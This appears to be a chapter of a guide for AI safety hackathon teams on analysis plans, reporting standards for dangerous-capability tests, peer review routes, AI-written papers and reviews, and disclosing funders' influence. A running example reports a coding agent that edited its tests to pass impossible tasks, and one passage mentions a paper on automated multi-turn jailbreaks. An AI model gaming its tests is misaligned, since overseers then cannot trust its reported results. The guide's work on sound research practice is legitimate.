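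Most sprint experiments produce research claims, so they need an analysis plan, which a weekend team can keep to half a page. Before the main run, the team writes down the question, the number of trials, the scoring rule and the comparison it will report, and saves them with a timestamp. It can still explore the data afterwards, as long as the paper separates planned results from unplanned ones. A plan would have exposed the lie detector's ten versions, because the team would have named only one in it.

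An independent replication can't be done in a weekend. A team with a promising new safeguard can still publish, but it has to present the result as a research claim that the safeguard stopped specific attacks on a specific model. The team can't claim that the safeguard reduces the risk of catastrophic misuse until another team has tried to break it.

The tiers leave a gap for alarming claims. The safety tier covers claims that a method reduces risk, but a report that a model has a dangerous ability stays in the research tier until somebody bases a decision on it. Yet a false alarm can mislead a legislature as badly as false reassurance. The authors may also not know that their paper has moved up a tier, because the official who cites it need not tell them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), advises evaluators to state a test's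 purpose and the uses it is meant to inform. This helps a little, since an official can then see when a use goes beyond what the authors intended.

### What Navaie found in published papers

Navaie scored a pilot sample of ten alignment papers against five yes-or-no markers and found no independent check in any of them. Only one paper met the marker for openness, and only one met the marker for complete reporting.

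Only the three papers about adversarial testing and the one about robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and such tests are the subject of that work. The other six papers, on training models with human preferences and on what happens inside models, did not report any.

The 95% interval for the share of independently checked papers, 0% to 27.8%, accounts only for sampling error, not coding mistakes. The high score for discussing limitations is less impressive than it looks, because the marker required only a substantive section beyond boilerplate. Navaie has registered a study of at least 30 papers with two coders, which should be more conclusive.

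Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 2017 to 2023, including OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, on each of the eight principles. A paper scored 0 if the practice was absent, 1 if it was partly present and 2 if the paper met the standard. The papers in each of the four research areas averaged 1 for matching claims to evidence. They averaged 0 for full reporting and for accounting for uncertainty, which requires a structured list of assumptions and possible failures. Together with the pilot, this suggests that authors readily write a paragraph on limitations but don't work out what would make their result wrong.

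Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the reported group averages range from 0 to 1. A paper could earn a 1 through strong checks by its own authors, so the higher averages don't show that outsiders had tested anything.

Navaie presents the exercise as a test of whether people can use the scoring scheme at all. The eight papers were hand-picked and can't represent the field. Two of the four areas had only one paper each, and none of the papers is recent. A second coder scored three of the papers and agreed on 83% of the 24 scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This is encouraging evidence that coders can apply the scheme consistently, but it rests on only 24 scores, and nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more often right.

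### Reporting tests of dangerous abilities

Some claims need a more detailed list. When an AI company says that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon, it usually relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") is such a list for benchmarks on chemical and biological dangers. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Version 1 has 28 criteria in six groups. A report scores one point for each criterion it meets fully, half a point if it meets only a stated minimum, and nothing otherwise.

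| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Who might misuse the model and how, which scores would rule the danger in or out, and a sample question |
| Test and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the answer key, and whether anyone compared an AI grader with human graders |
| Getting the model's best performance | The exact version, which safeguards were on, and the prompts and tools used |
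| Results | Average or maximum scores, a confidence interval, and the number of runs |
| Comparison | How human experts did and under what conditions, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what evidence would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release |

Some criteria apply only to tests with human graders, and others only to tests with AI graders. A company gets credit only for information in the report itself. If it leaves out human scores that a benchmark's designers published elsewhere, it gets no credit for them. Under the strictest criterion, the company must state what results would have overturned its conclusion. For full marks, the report must also state whether the company registered this in advance, either publicly or with a credible outside party.

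STREAM sets standards only for reporting. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a report could meet them while describing a badly flawed test, and they warn against using a score to decide whether a model is safe. A high score means an expert has enough information to find the flaws. STREAM also offers only preliminary guidance, in an appendix, on uplift studies, the experiments that measure how much an AI system improves people's performance.

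A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025), applied the standard to three reports that predate STREAM, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven, even partly. None of the reports gave a sample question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions that would have overturned the conclusion.

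Leaving out one detail can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI's report gave o3 and its predecessor o1 the same score, 59%, on a test of virology troubleshooting, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version with one correct answer per question. After the report came out, SecureBio, the non-profit behind the test, published a recommendation to use a harder version, in which the model must pick every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report named the format it had used but didn't explain why it mattered, so a reader couldn't tell that the easier version might have been too easy to show a difference between the models.

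All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they concede that the scoring involved judgement. They usually had two people score each test separately, settled disagreements as a group and invited the companies to object. They also chose reports that were already unusually detailed, so the average company at the time would probably have scored lower. The models are now more than a year old, and current reports may be better.

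Other standards have followed. NIST, the American standards agency, took comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft guide to automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) is looser than STREAM and describes itself as a permissive standard rather than a prescriptive checklist. It links the report to records of individual test runs and to background on the benchmark.

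A sprint team does not need all 28 criteria, but it can meet several of them with a sentence each. It can name the exact model version and say whether the safeguards were on. It can also give the number of questions and runs, compare the AI grader with a person on a sample, and state what result would have changed its mind.

### Do checklists slow small teams or become ritual?

Small teams have the least time for all this. A company can assign someone to documentation, while a student with a weekend result has to choose between filling in a form and running another experiment. Navaie concedes that the code adds a real burden of paperwork, packaging and outside checks, that it might deter exploratory work, and that it could favour well-funded laboratories unless support is provided. Navaie suggests remedies such as replication grants, free computing for people who check results, and help from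 conferences in preparing code for release.

The usual reply is that work with higher stakes has to meet more requirements. An exploratory post needs honest labels and a disclosure of interests, which take minutes. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that answering their opening question, whether a paper makes a frontier safety claim, also takes minutes, and that a full inventory may take several hours. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers to their own criteria and found that many needed only a few sentences. Both groups are promoting their own schemes, but their estimates are plausible for a team that kept good records. Papers from teams with poor records will take longer to check and need the check most.

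The harder problem is keeping disclosure from becoming a ritual. Limitations sections show the risk, since nearly every paper in Navaie's pilot had one and none cited an outside check. McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent empty answers by asking concrete questions. A general question about how the test was developed invites a vague answer, but authors who are asked "Was the answer key reviewed independently?" must make a claim that could turn out to be false. Navaie would add random audits of accepted papers and a lottery that sends some high-stakes claims to outside teams. The lottery is also meant to stop laboratories from escaping checks by placing their strongest claims in a lower tier. Both measures need money and an organization to run them, and a weekend event is unlikely to have either.

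The reply about stakes works well for authors who describe their claims honestly, since they can either weaken the sentence or do more work, but it works less well when others raise the stakes later. A team can't run a deployment-critical audit on every sprint report in case a minister quotes it. It can still do the clean rerun and read its outputs, because an error in the main number is harmful at any tier. It can also add a sentence beside that number stating what the result doesn't show. For the coding agent, that might be, "We tested one agent on impossible tasks, so this rate doesn't measure how often it cheats in ordinary work."

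## Choosing who outside the team reviews the paper

A team can rerun its code and read its outputs and still miss a wrong assumption that all its members share. Finding it usually takes someone from outside the team.

The choice of reviewer depends on what the team wants from the review. To fix mistakes before release, the team needs quick criticism, preferably in private. To convince strangers that the result is sound, it needs a reviewer whose verdict they can see, and this kind of review usually takes longer.

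### Six routes

| Route | Wait for first comments | Depth | Cost | Who sees the draft | What a good outcome tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited expert comments | Days to a few weeks | High on the point the expert knows about | Free, or a few hundred dollars | Only the people invited | Little, unless the expert publishes the comments |
| Forum discussion | Hours to days | Anything from no reading to a full reanalysis | Free | Everyone | Nothing by itself, though the comments may be informative |
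| Workshop review | About a month | Usually a quick read by two or three people | Free to submit, but attending costs money | Reviewers and organisers | The work is on topic and has no glaring fault |
| Conference review | Two or three months | A closer read, usually without rerunning anything | As for workshops | Reviewers and chairs | Several researchers thought it better than most submissions |
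| Journal review | Usually months | Potentially the highest, with several rounds of revision | Free to several thousand dollars | Editors and reviewers, unless the journal requires a preprint | Reviewers were satisfied after the authors answered them |
| Paid public evaluation | Weeks to months | High if the organiser finds the right people | A few hundred dollars per evaluator, normally from the organiser's funds | Usually everyone, since the paper is already public | The evaluators' reasons and ratings, good or bad |

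These are typical cases, and there is little evidence on which route catches the most errors. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel et al., 2025) discusses many possible reforms and also says that a fair assessment would need better data.

Inviting comments gives most sprint teams the most useful feedback for the effort. Two people are often enough, one who knows the method and one who knows the risk the paper is about. They are more likely to help if the team sends the main claim, the results table and a specific question. The team studying the coding agent that edited its tests, for example, could ask someone who builds such tests whether the tasks were really impossible to solve honestly. But friends are gentle critics, and their comments aren't public. Readers can't tell whether an expert thanked in the acknowledgements told the team that its conclusion was wrong.

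Forums give quick comments from strangers. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), an account of a small publication for alignment research, says that forums provide feedback within hours or days from the people most interested, whereas a journal editor has to guess who those people are. A team can improve its chances of useful comments by putting the claim it trusts least near the top of the post. But a forum is unsuitable for a draft that contains an unfixed weakness in somebody's system, because posting the draft makes it public.

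Paid public evaluation gives authors expert criticism and lets readers see it. The Unjournal, the main example, pays evaluators to assess and rate papers, then publishes the results. It doesn't publish the papers, so authors can still send them to a journal. According to The Unjournal's *Brief version of call*, evaluators get $200 to $400 on average for a complete, on-time evaluation, and the best work also wins prizes. The Unjournal concentrates on economics, social science and the evaluation of aid and policy programmes.

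Outside review has been too slow for at least one prominent argument about AI. In October 2025, Toby Ord argued in a forum post that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good answers, was a very inefficient way to improve them and might be near its effective limit. His numbers depended on slopes he read from charts with redacted axes. The Unjournal's *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), a planning page from April, reported that nobody had independently audited those numbers and that the time for a rapid response had passed. By then other groups had published results that changed the evidence, and Ord was predicting "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The Unjournal was still asking its advisers whether to evaluate the post, and it had no settled strategy for AI safety after more than a year of following the field.

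### How strict workshops are

A workshop is the easiest formal venue for a sprint team to get into. Each workshop's organisers set their own acceptance standard, and some set it before seeing the work, as AIMII did for the top sprint teams.

Few workshops publish their acceptance rates. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that used a workshop to test machine-written papers, put the usual rate at 60–70%, against 20–30% for the main conferences. To illustrate why the difference matters with invented numbers, suppose half of all submissions are sound. A workshop that accepts 80% of the sound papers and 50% of the unsound ones accepts 65% overall, and about 62% of those are sound, little better than the 50% among submissions. A conference that accepts 40% of the sound papers and 10% of the unsound ones accepts 25% overall, and 80% of those are sound. Rejection by this conference is weaker evidence than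 acceptance, because 40% of the papers it rejects are sound.

In *Attention Authors* (2025), the preprint server arXiv announced that its computer science section would consider survey articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had accepted them and they had completed peer review. A survey article summarises existing research, and a position paper argues for an opinion. arXiv says that workshop review is generally less rigorous than traditional peer review and will not satisfy the rule.

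arXiv introduced the rule because of the volume of survey articles it was receiving. The news site 404 Media reported that hundreds arrived each month, that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", and that language models had made them easy to produce. arXiv had never promised to take such papers and presented the change as stricter enforcement.

Critics reply that specialists running a workshop in their niche often review better than reviewers at an overloaded conference. That may well be true of some workshops, but a moderator can't easily tell a careful workshop from a lax one, so a blanket rule is understandable. The rule doesn't affect ordinary experimental papers, but a sprint team that has written a policy proposal or a survey of safeguards can't use a workshop acceptance to get it onto arXiv.

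Even experimental reports may have trouble getting onto arXiv. *Policies for specific content types* lists course projects, undergraduate research, proposals for future research and "very short work" among the things that arXiv typically refuses. A four-page sprint report is at some risk of refusal, and the risk is greater if it mostly describes what the team would do with more time. Authors can post a permanent, citable copy elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, offers Stanford authors an immediate DOI (a permanent identifier) for surveys and position papers that arXiv now turns away.

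Teams that write with AI also need to check every reference before they post. In July, the physics magazine CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. A team finishing its report at five in the morning could easily miss these errors.

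### Machine-written papers at workshops

Sakana ran its test at ICLR 2025. Its system, The AI Scientist-v2, came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote the papers. The company's staff picked three papers and, with the organisers' consent, submitted them to a workshop that welcomed negative results. The reviewers knew that some submissions might be machine-written but not which ones. They gave one paper scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two scored too low. Sakana withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed, and said that none of the three met its own standard for a main conference.

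The test showed that a machine-written paper could pass workshop review in early 2025. It couldn't show how often this would happen, because it included only three papers, which people had chosen from a larger batch.

Later that year Intology, a start-up, said that its system had a safety paper accepted to the main track of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. The paper described an automated way to break chatbots' safeguards over several turns of conversation. Mirror, an online journal, now publishes studies of language models that language models have conducted and written by themselves. But stronger agents have also failed to satisfy better-informed reviewers, as both agents did in the Kirgis study.

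When papers take little work to produce, acceptance becomes a weaker signal of quality, even if reviewers don't get any worse. If a worthless paper has a one in five chance of acceptance at a workshop, an author who submits ten of them has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted. Readers see what was accepted and don't know about the rejections.

### The Alignment journal

The Alignment journal is trying to offer closer and faster review than a conference. When its editors announced its staff and scope in *The Alignment Journal*, they were inviting selected authors to submit and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Other authors could email to ask for an invitation.

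Most sprint reports won't qualify. The editors want a claim whose importance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. They will decline to review benchmark papers, tests of dangerous abilities that contain no theoretical advance, and attacks on safeguards that don't engage with theory. They wouldn't review a report showing only that one agent edited its tests in 6 of 50 trials, but they might review an explanation of when agents in general cheat that used those trials as evidence. They are unlikely to review policy papers at present.

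For papers that do fit, a senior editor normally recruits an action editor to run the review, and researchers can volunteer to review a particular manuscript. Reviewers and authors then discuss the paper in private. The plan is to keep reviewers anonymous at this stage and publish their names by default if the paper is accepted. Publishing names should discourage lazy praise, but it does less to prevent unfair rejection, because reviewers of rejected papers stay anonymous.

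Each accepted paper will also carry a "reviewer abstract", in which a reviewer tells potential readers what the paper contributes, where it is weak and who should read it. The reviewer should also point out any code or data that others would need but the authors have not shared. The editors tried the format with the proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference held in August 2025. Daniel Herrmann, reviewing a decision theory paper there, warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for new mathematics might be disappointed.

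Authors don't have to endorse the reviewer abstract, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't get the abstract changed, so the harshest abstracts may never appear. At ODYSSEY, the editors feared conflict over the wording but found very little.

The journal does not keep the paper itself secret. Authors normally have to post a preprint under their own names before they submit, and manuscripts under review appear on the journal's website. A team that needs advice on whether its results are safe to publish has to get it elsewhere.

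### Paying reviewers

The journal's editors expect to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 for a review. Under the scale they have proposed as a starting point, a reviewer earns $100 plus $20 for each page outside the appendices, and double that if the review is excellent. The reviewer earns another $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing the reviewer abstract.

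For a 20-page paper, the basic fee is $500. A standard review that arrives within three weeks earns one speed bonus, for a total of $600. An excellent review within two weeks earns $1,000 plus $200 for speed, and the reviewer abstract brings the total to $1,500. For an eight-page sprint report, the same two reviews would earn $360 and $1,020.

The editors think it is reasonable to spend an average of about $3,000 a paper on reviews. They estimate that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so the reviews would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost. This argument is much weaker for a sprint report, which cost the Bogotá site about $310.

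Payment could distort reviewers' judgement, because they might suspect that a favourable verdict pays better. ODYSSEY's editors promised the same rates for positive and negative reviews. This addresses the obvious problem, but an editor still decides which reviews are excellent. That decision makes a $500 difference to the reviewer's pay on a 20-page paper, and an editor who likes the paper may be less impressed by a hostile review.

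Editors might also send paid work to their friends. The journal has arranged for an advisory board member to hear complaints against its editors as ombudsman, and has promised to publish aggregate data about its process. The ombudsman can help only if someone notices the favouritism, so the published data should include how much of the money goes to the same few people.

Another objection is that outsiders may see the scheme as a way for researchers to pocket charitable money. The editors reply that the public gets a reviewer abstract in return, which is a fair answer as long as the abstracts are good. They also accept that paying by the page gives an editor with a tight budget a reason to prefer short papers, but they consider this tolerable because long papers take reviewers more time.

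The editors' weakest reply concerns people who can't take the money, including many government scientists and some foreign students. They offer to give the fee to a charity of the reviewer's choice but concede that this is a much weaker incentive. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute are among those affected, so the scheme may do least to attract some of the people best qualified to review tests of dangerous abilities.

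The general reply is that payment is an experiment, which the editors will change or abandon if it goes badly. There is little evidence so far on how well it works. For the first ILIAD proceedings, the predecessor to ODYSSEY's, the organisers assigned each submitting author two papers at random. People often reviewed work outside their expertise, and the nine papers took more than eight months to appear. *Proceedings of ILIAD* calls the delay "silly" and sets a target of two months. At ODYSSEY the first reports came promptly, but replies in the later discussion were slow. Conference deadlines may explain the difference. When the editors described the results, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought.

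Sprint organisers who hope to save money by having teams review each other risk getting poor reviews if they assign papers at random. Matching reviewers to papers they understand probably matters at least as much as paying them.

### Reviews written by AI

An AI system can review a paper in minutes, but venues disagree about whether it should. ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, let authors and reviewers state a preference between two policies. One bans language models from reviewing altogether, and the other lets reviewers use them to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to form judgements. In surveys beforehand, about 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the ban and about 30% the looser policy.

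ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for conferences on language processing, can class a reviewer as "highly irresponsible" for faults that include submitting AI-generated reviews, and may bar that reviewer from submitting papers in the next cycle. The Alignment journal's editors intend to let reviewers make full use of AI, partly because they doubt anyone can enforce a ban, and will hold each reviewer responsible for the review.

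AAAI, a general AI conference, went furthest by giving each of the 22,977 submissions to its 2026 meeting one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. The reviews cost less than a dollar each and were ready within a day. In 5,834 survey responses, people rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the largest advantages in finding technical errors, raising points nobody had considered and suggesting improvements to the presentation. About 47% of reviewers said the AI had caught something humans would struggle to catch, and about 49% said it had missed something humans would catch. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation.

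These survey figures record opinions, while Litvak counted how many planted errors AI systems caught. Both suggest that AI reviewers are good at spotting a wrong formula or an inconsistent table but worse at judging whether a result is new or important. They are therefore useful for checking a weekend report, where small mistakes are common, but a poor guide to whether the question was worth asking. They also quibble, write too much and sometimes misread the paper.

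AI can also help human reviewers write better reviews. At ICLR 2025, an AI system checked more than 20,000 randomly selected reviews for vague comments, rude language and complaints already addressed in the paper, and sent private suggestions to the reviewers. Of those who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. People who compared the versions without knowing which was which preferred the revised one 89% of the time. The revised reviews were clearer and more useful, but the experiment didn't test whether they caught more errors.

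A reviewer who reads an AI's report on a paper first may just check the points it lists. The Alignment journal's editors therefore plan to withhold any AI report until the human reviewers have submitted theirs.

A reviewer who pastes an unpublished manuscript into a public chatbot also puts its confidentiality at risk, because the company that runs the chatbot receives a copy and may store it or train on it. ACL Rolling Review treats everything reviewers receive about a submission as confidential, and the Nature journals forbid reviewers to upload manuscripts to outside services. AAAI's contract with its supplier allowed the supplier to receive temporary copies but not to store them, log them or use them for training.

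Authors may upload their own draft to a review service if everyone on the team agrees, but safety papers need more caution than most. A draft might describe an unfixed weakness in one company's chatbot, and a competitor might own the review service. If the draft contains hazardous biological details, the team should remove them before uploading it or keep the draft offline. The team can avoid sending the paper to anyone by running an open model on its own computer, though the review may be worse.

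### Which sprint reports to review in depth

ODYSSEY's figures give a rough idea of the cost of reviewing a whole hackathon properly. Its organisers offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the reviewer abstract. They estimated about $850 a paper, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus the abstract. At that rate, reviewing the roughly 85 reports from the April biosecurity event would cost about $72,000.

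Finding reviewers would be harder than funding the reviews. The event would need about 212 reviews. At one working day each, they would take a single expert around ten months of full-time work. The April judges wrote a similar number of reviews, but a volunteer with five or six entries can't spend a day on each.

Organisers should therefore choose which reports get a full review, and prize rankings are a poor way to do it. A novel idea can win without anyone being likely to act on it. A dull measurement further down the list may persuade a company to change its safeguards. A better rule is to ask two questions about each report:

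1. Is somebody outside the research community likely to act on its main claim within about six months?
2. If the claim is wrong, would acting on it do harm that is hard to undo?

Reports that get a yes to both questions go to reviewers first. A DNA screening tool that a synthesis company wants to install would qualify, because it could miss dangerous orders that the company's current tool catches. The experiment with 50 impossible programming tasks would qualify only if a regulator was about to cite it. A speculative theory of how models learn would not qualify because it can wait for journal review, even though it may turn out to be the most valuable report of the weekend.

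If too many reports qualify for outside review, organisers should start with those whose code and data a reviewer can inspect. A team that won't show its code and data to a reviewer, even in confidence, should have to weaken its claim, so that it can't avoid scrutiny by withholding them. For biological work, at least one reviewer needs to know the relevant biology.

With $12,000, organisers could buy AI reviews of all 85 reports and full reviews of ten of them. Specialised AI review services charge about $30 to $50 a paper, so at $40 each the AI reviews would cost $3,400. The remaining $8,600 would cover ten full reviews at $850 each. The Alignment journal's editors are unsure whether the specialised services do better than a good prompt to an ordinary model.

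Eight of those ten could go to the reports that the two questions pick out, and the other two to reports drawn at random from the remaining 77. The random draws test whether the rule is missing serious errors, but only over several events. If a third of the unselected reports had a serious fault, two draws would miss them all about 44% of the time, and ten draws over five events would do so less than 2% of the time.

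## Disclosing who paid and what they could influence

A reviewer can find a wrong formula without knowing who paid for the work, but to judge whether the authors were free to publish a different result, the reviewer needs to know facts such as who suggested the question and who could hold the paper back. Only the authors and their sponsors have this information, so the authors have to disclose it.

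### What to disclose

Many disclosures only name the funder. RUSI's *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a British think tank's study of how outsiders can safely examine the most advanced models, has a two-sentence disclaimer. It states that Google's support made the project possible and that the views are not necessarily Google's. Google builds such models and would have to grant the access. The disclaimer doesn't give the amount or state whether Google proposed the topic or read drafts. If Google had no influence, RUSI could have said so in one more sentence.

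A full disclosure covers eight kinds of tie.

| Tie | What the authors should state |
|---|---|
| Money and prizes | Who paid, how much, and whether any of it depended on the result |
| Computing credits | Their value and who supplied them |
| Early or special model access | The version, the conditions, and whether other people can get the same access |
| Employment | Current and recent jobs and consulting, plus job offers and applications |
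| Shareholdings | Shares or options in the sponsor, the companies tested and their competitors |
| Choice of question | Who proposed it, and who chose the models and test cases |
| Control of the text | Whether the sponsor could see, delay, change or block it, and what changes it asked for |
| Judging | Whether the sponsor chose or employed any of the judges, mentors or reviewers |

Authors easily forget to disclose free credits and model access because no money changes hands. But a team with $400 of free credits can run experiments it might not otherwise afford, and it may want more credits next year. Early access also creates an access asymmetry, because the authors have models, data or computing that an independent replicator does not.

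Several small financial ties to one company can add up to a large one. MIT's *Policy and Procedures on Conflicts of Interest in Research* (2017) therefore defines an aggregate, the total received from a single entity in forms such as pay, sponsored travel and shares. If an author receives a $2,000 speaking fee, a $1,500 trip and $4,000 of shares from one company, readers should see the $7,500 total.

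A sponsor can mislead people with accurate research by choosing which questions to fund. *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, an essay about an open letter on AI companies' funding of philosophers, describes how industries have drawn attention away from their own products by paying for sound studies of other possible causes of a harm. An AI company could do the same by funding ten honest papers on a danger its model handles well and none on a danger it handles badly, and a reviewer who checked all ten might find nothing wrong.

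The essay also argues that charitable foundations shape research as much as companies do, and that disclosing their funding achieves little when readers share the foundation's politics. AI safety has a similar problem, because a charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophes may prefer alarming results, and its grantees know this. They should disclose its grants as fully as they would a company's.

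It is harder to decide which personal relationships authors should disclose. The open letter asks for disclosure of close personal relationships with employees of relevant companies, and the essay says this probably goes too far. In a field as small as AI safety, many authors would have to list many of their friends. A reasonable minimum is to disclose partners and other household members who work at these companies, since their salaries and shares affect the author's own finances.

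### Rules at journals, conferences and sprints

Medical journals have the most developed rules. Many follow the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). On its disclosure form, authors list all support for the paper, however long ago it began, and other ties from the past 36 months, including consulting fees, travel, patents, shares and gifts of equipment. The ICMJE also expects authors to describe the sponsor's part in designing the study, analysing the data, writing the paper and deciding to submit it, or to state that the sponsor had none. It tells them to avoid agreements that let a sponsor interfere with their access to the data or their freedom to publish.

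These rules can be short. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) notes that the ICMJE's policy takes up about a page, and that it is standard to cover ties going back several years. *PNAS*, for example, treats ties from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

The NeurIPS paper template requires authors to declare funding (financial support for the work) and competing interests (related financial activities outside it). It has no separate line for the sponsor's rights over the text, so a statement with as little detail as RUSI's could satisfy it.

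Workshop organisers set their own disclosure rules. Many borrow a conference template with its funding section, but they decide whether anyone checks it. Sprints may not ask for any disclosure. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues don't mention a declaration of interests when they describe what teams submit to the April biosecurity hackathon. Sprint organisers could fix this by adding a disclosure section, based on the eight ties above, to the report template. A team with no sponsor could fill it in with one sentence, which would still be useful because without it readers can't tell whether the team had no sponsor or didn't think to mention one.

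### Sponsors who also mentor and judge

The April hackathon had four track sponsors: CBAI, a research and training group, for DNA screening; Equistamp for pandemic early warning; Fourth Eon Bio for biosecurity tools; and Sentinel Bio for benchtop synthesisers. In an abstract written before the event, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues said all four would also provide mentors and judges. A sponsor could therefore mentor a team and later score its report. The abstract doesn't make clear whether judges could score entries in their own employer's track or from teams they had mentored.

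Sprint projects received about 2.6 reviews on average, so a single judge supplied almost 40% of a typical entry's score. The direct prizes were small: $1,000 for each track and $2,000 for the best projects overall. But the DNA screening track also offered a fast route into CBAI's own fellowship, which is worth far more to an early-career researcher than a share of $1,000.

This doesn't mean anyone judged unfairly. A fellowship programme mostly wants to find good researchers, so its interests are close to those of an honest judge. A sponsor that sold screening software would have a more serious conflict, because a good entry might show that its product misses dangerous orders. Sponsors' staff may also be among the few people who understand the subject, so excluding them could leave an event with independent judges who know little biology.

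The organisers disclosed the arrangement in their abstract, but entrants were more likely to see the public event pages. Apart Research's page for the Berlin site listed sponsors for three of the four tracks, left out Equistamp, and did not mention sponsors supplying judges. Adding each judge's employer to the page would have taken almost no effort.

### A vague statement and a usable one

Suppose a team at another sprint compares how often two companies' chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The sponsor, an invented company called Larkfield AI, makes one of them. Three weeks later the team posts its paper online with this statement:

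> This work was supported by Larkfield AI. The views expressed are the authors' own. The authors declare no competing interests.

A usable statement would be longer:

> Larkfield AI makes one of the two chatbots we compared. It gave us $400 of computing credits and access to its new model nine days before the public release. We paid $60 to use the other chatbot. Larkfield sponsored our track and proposed comparing refusal rates. We chose the prompts and wrote the scoring rule before we saw any answers. Under our agreement, Larkfield could read this paper for 14 days before we posted it and ask us to remove confidential technical details, but it could not block the paper or change the results. It asked us to remove the name of an unreleased feature, which we did, and to drop the 12 prompts on which its chatbot did worst, which we refused to do. One of our three judges works for Larkfield,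 and we won the track's $1,000 prize. A.B. was a paid consultant to Larkfield until May 2025. C.D. owns about $3,000 of shares in the other chatbot's maker. E.F. has applied for a job at Larkfield. We have had no other financial ties to either company in the past 36 months.

The vague version is also false, since all three authors have competing interests. The longer one takes perhaps twenty minutes to write, and it lets readers look at the 12 prompts Larkfield wanted to remove and recalculate the scores without them. Readers can also see that the team tested a pre-release version, which may differ from the one they can use. The team could address this by rerunning some of the prompts after the public release.

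If the agreement had allowed Larkfield to veto the paper, the statement should have said, "Larkfield could have blocked this paper." Readers would then have known that similar studies with worse results might exist.

Some of these details are awkward to publish. E.F.'s current employer, for example, may not know about the job application. The team could write that "one author" has applied, or E.F. could stay out of the scoring and the choice of prompts. Leaving the application out altogether would be worse, because someone hoping to join a company has a reason not to embarrass it.

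### FrontierMath and its funder

The best-known failure of disclosure in AI testing involved FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a respected research group that studies trends in AI, released it in November 2024 and kept nearly all the problems private so that AI models couldn't learn the answers. The first versions of the paper did not mention that OpenAI had funded the work.

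On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. OpenAI presented the test as Epoch's. The same day, Epoch posted a new version of the paper with a footnote thanking OpenAI for its support. Few people noticed until January 2025, when a contractor on the project complained on LessWrong that many of the people who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

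Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, replied that Epoch had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the o3 launch, and he said it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. He also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed with Epoch not to train models on them.

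Later that month, in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch gave the details the first paper should have included. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions. Epoch was finalising a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive only the statements.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. But a company can benefit from seeing a test without training on it. Its staff can learn which branches of mathematics the problems cover, or test several versions of a model and announce the best. A verbal promise not to train on the problems doesn't prevent either, and readers in December had no reason to ask about them.

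In April 2025, Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public and got about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's own December score is weak evidence of misconduct, because the released model was not the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably used more computing power, and the two sets of problems differed. But the gap does show why a funder's reported score on a benchmark it paid for needs an outside check.

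Epoch now tells readers about OpenAI's ownership and access, and when it added a harder tier of problems in 2025, it withheld some of them from OpenAI. These changes helped the contributors less, because they had already done the work, and some might have refused if they had known who was paying.

### Whether disclosure protects readers

The best evidence on sponsorship and disclosure comes from outside AI. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by manufacturers were 27% more likely to report that the product worked (95% interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies report that a product worked, a 27% increase means that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies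 do.

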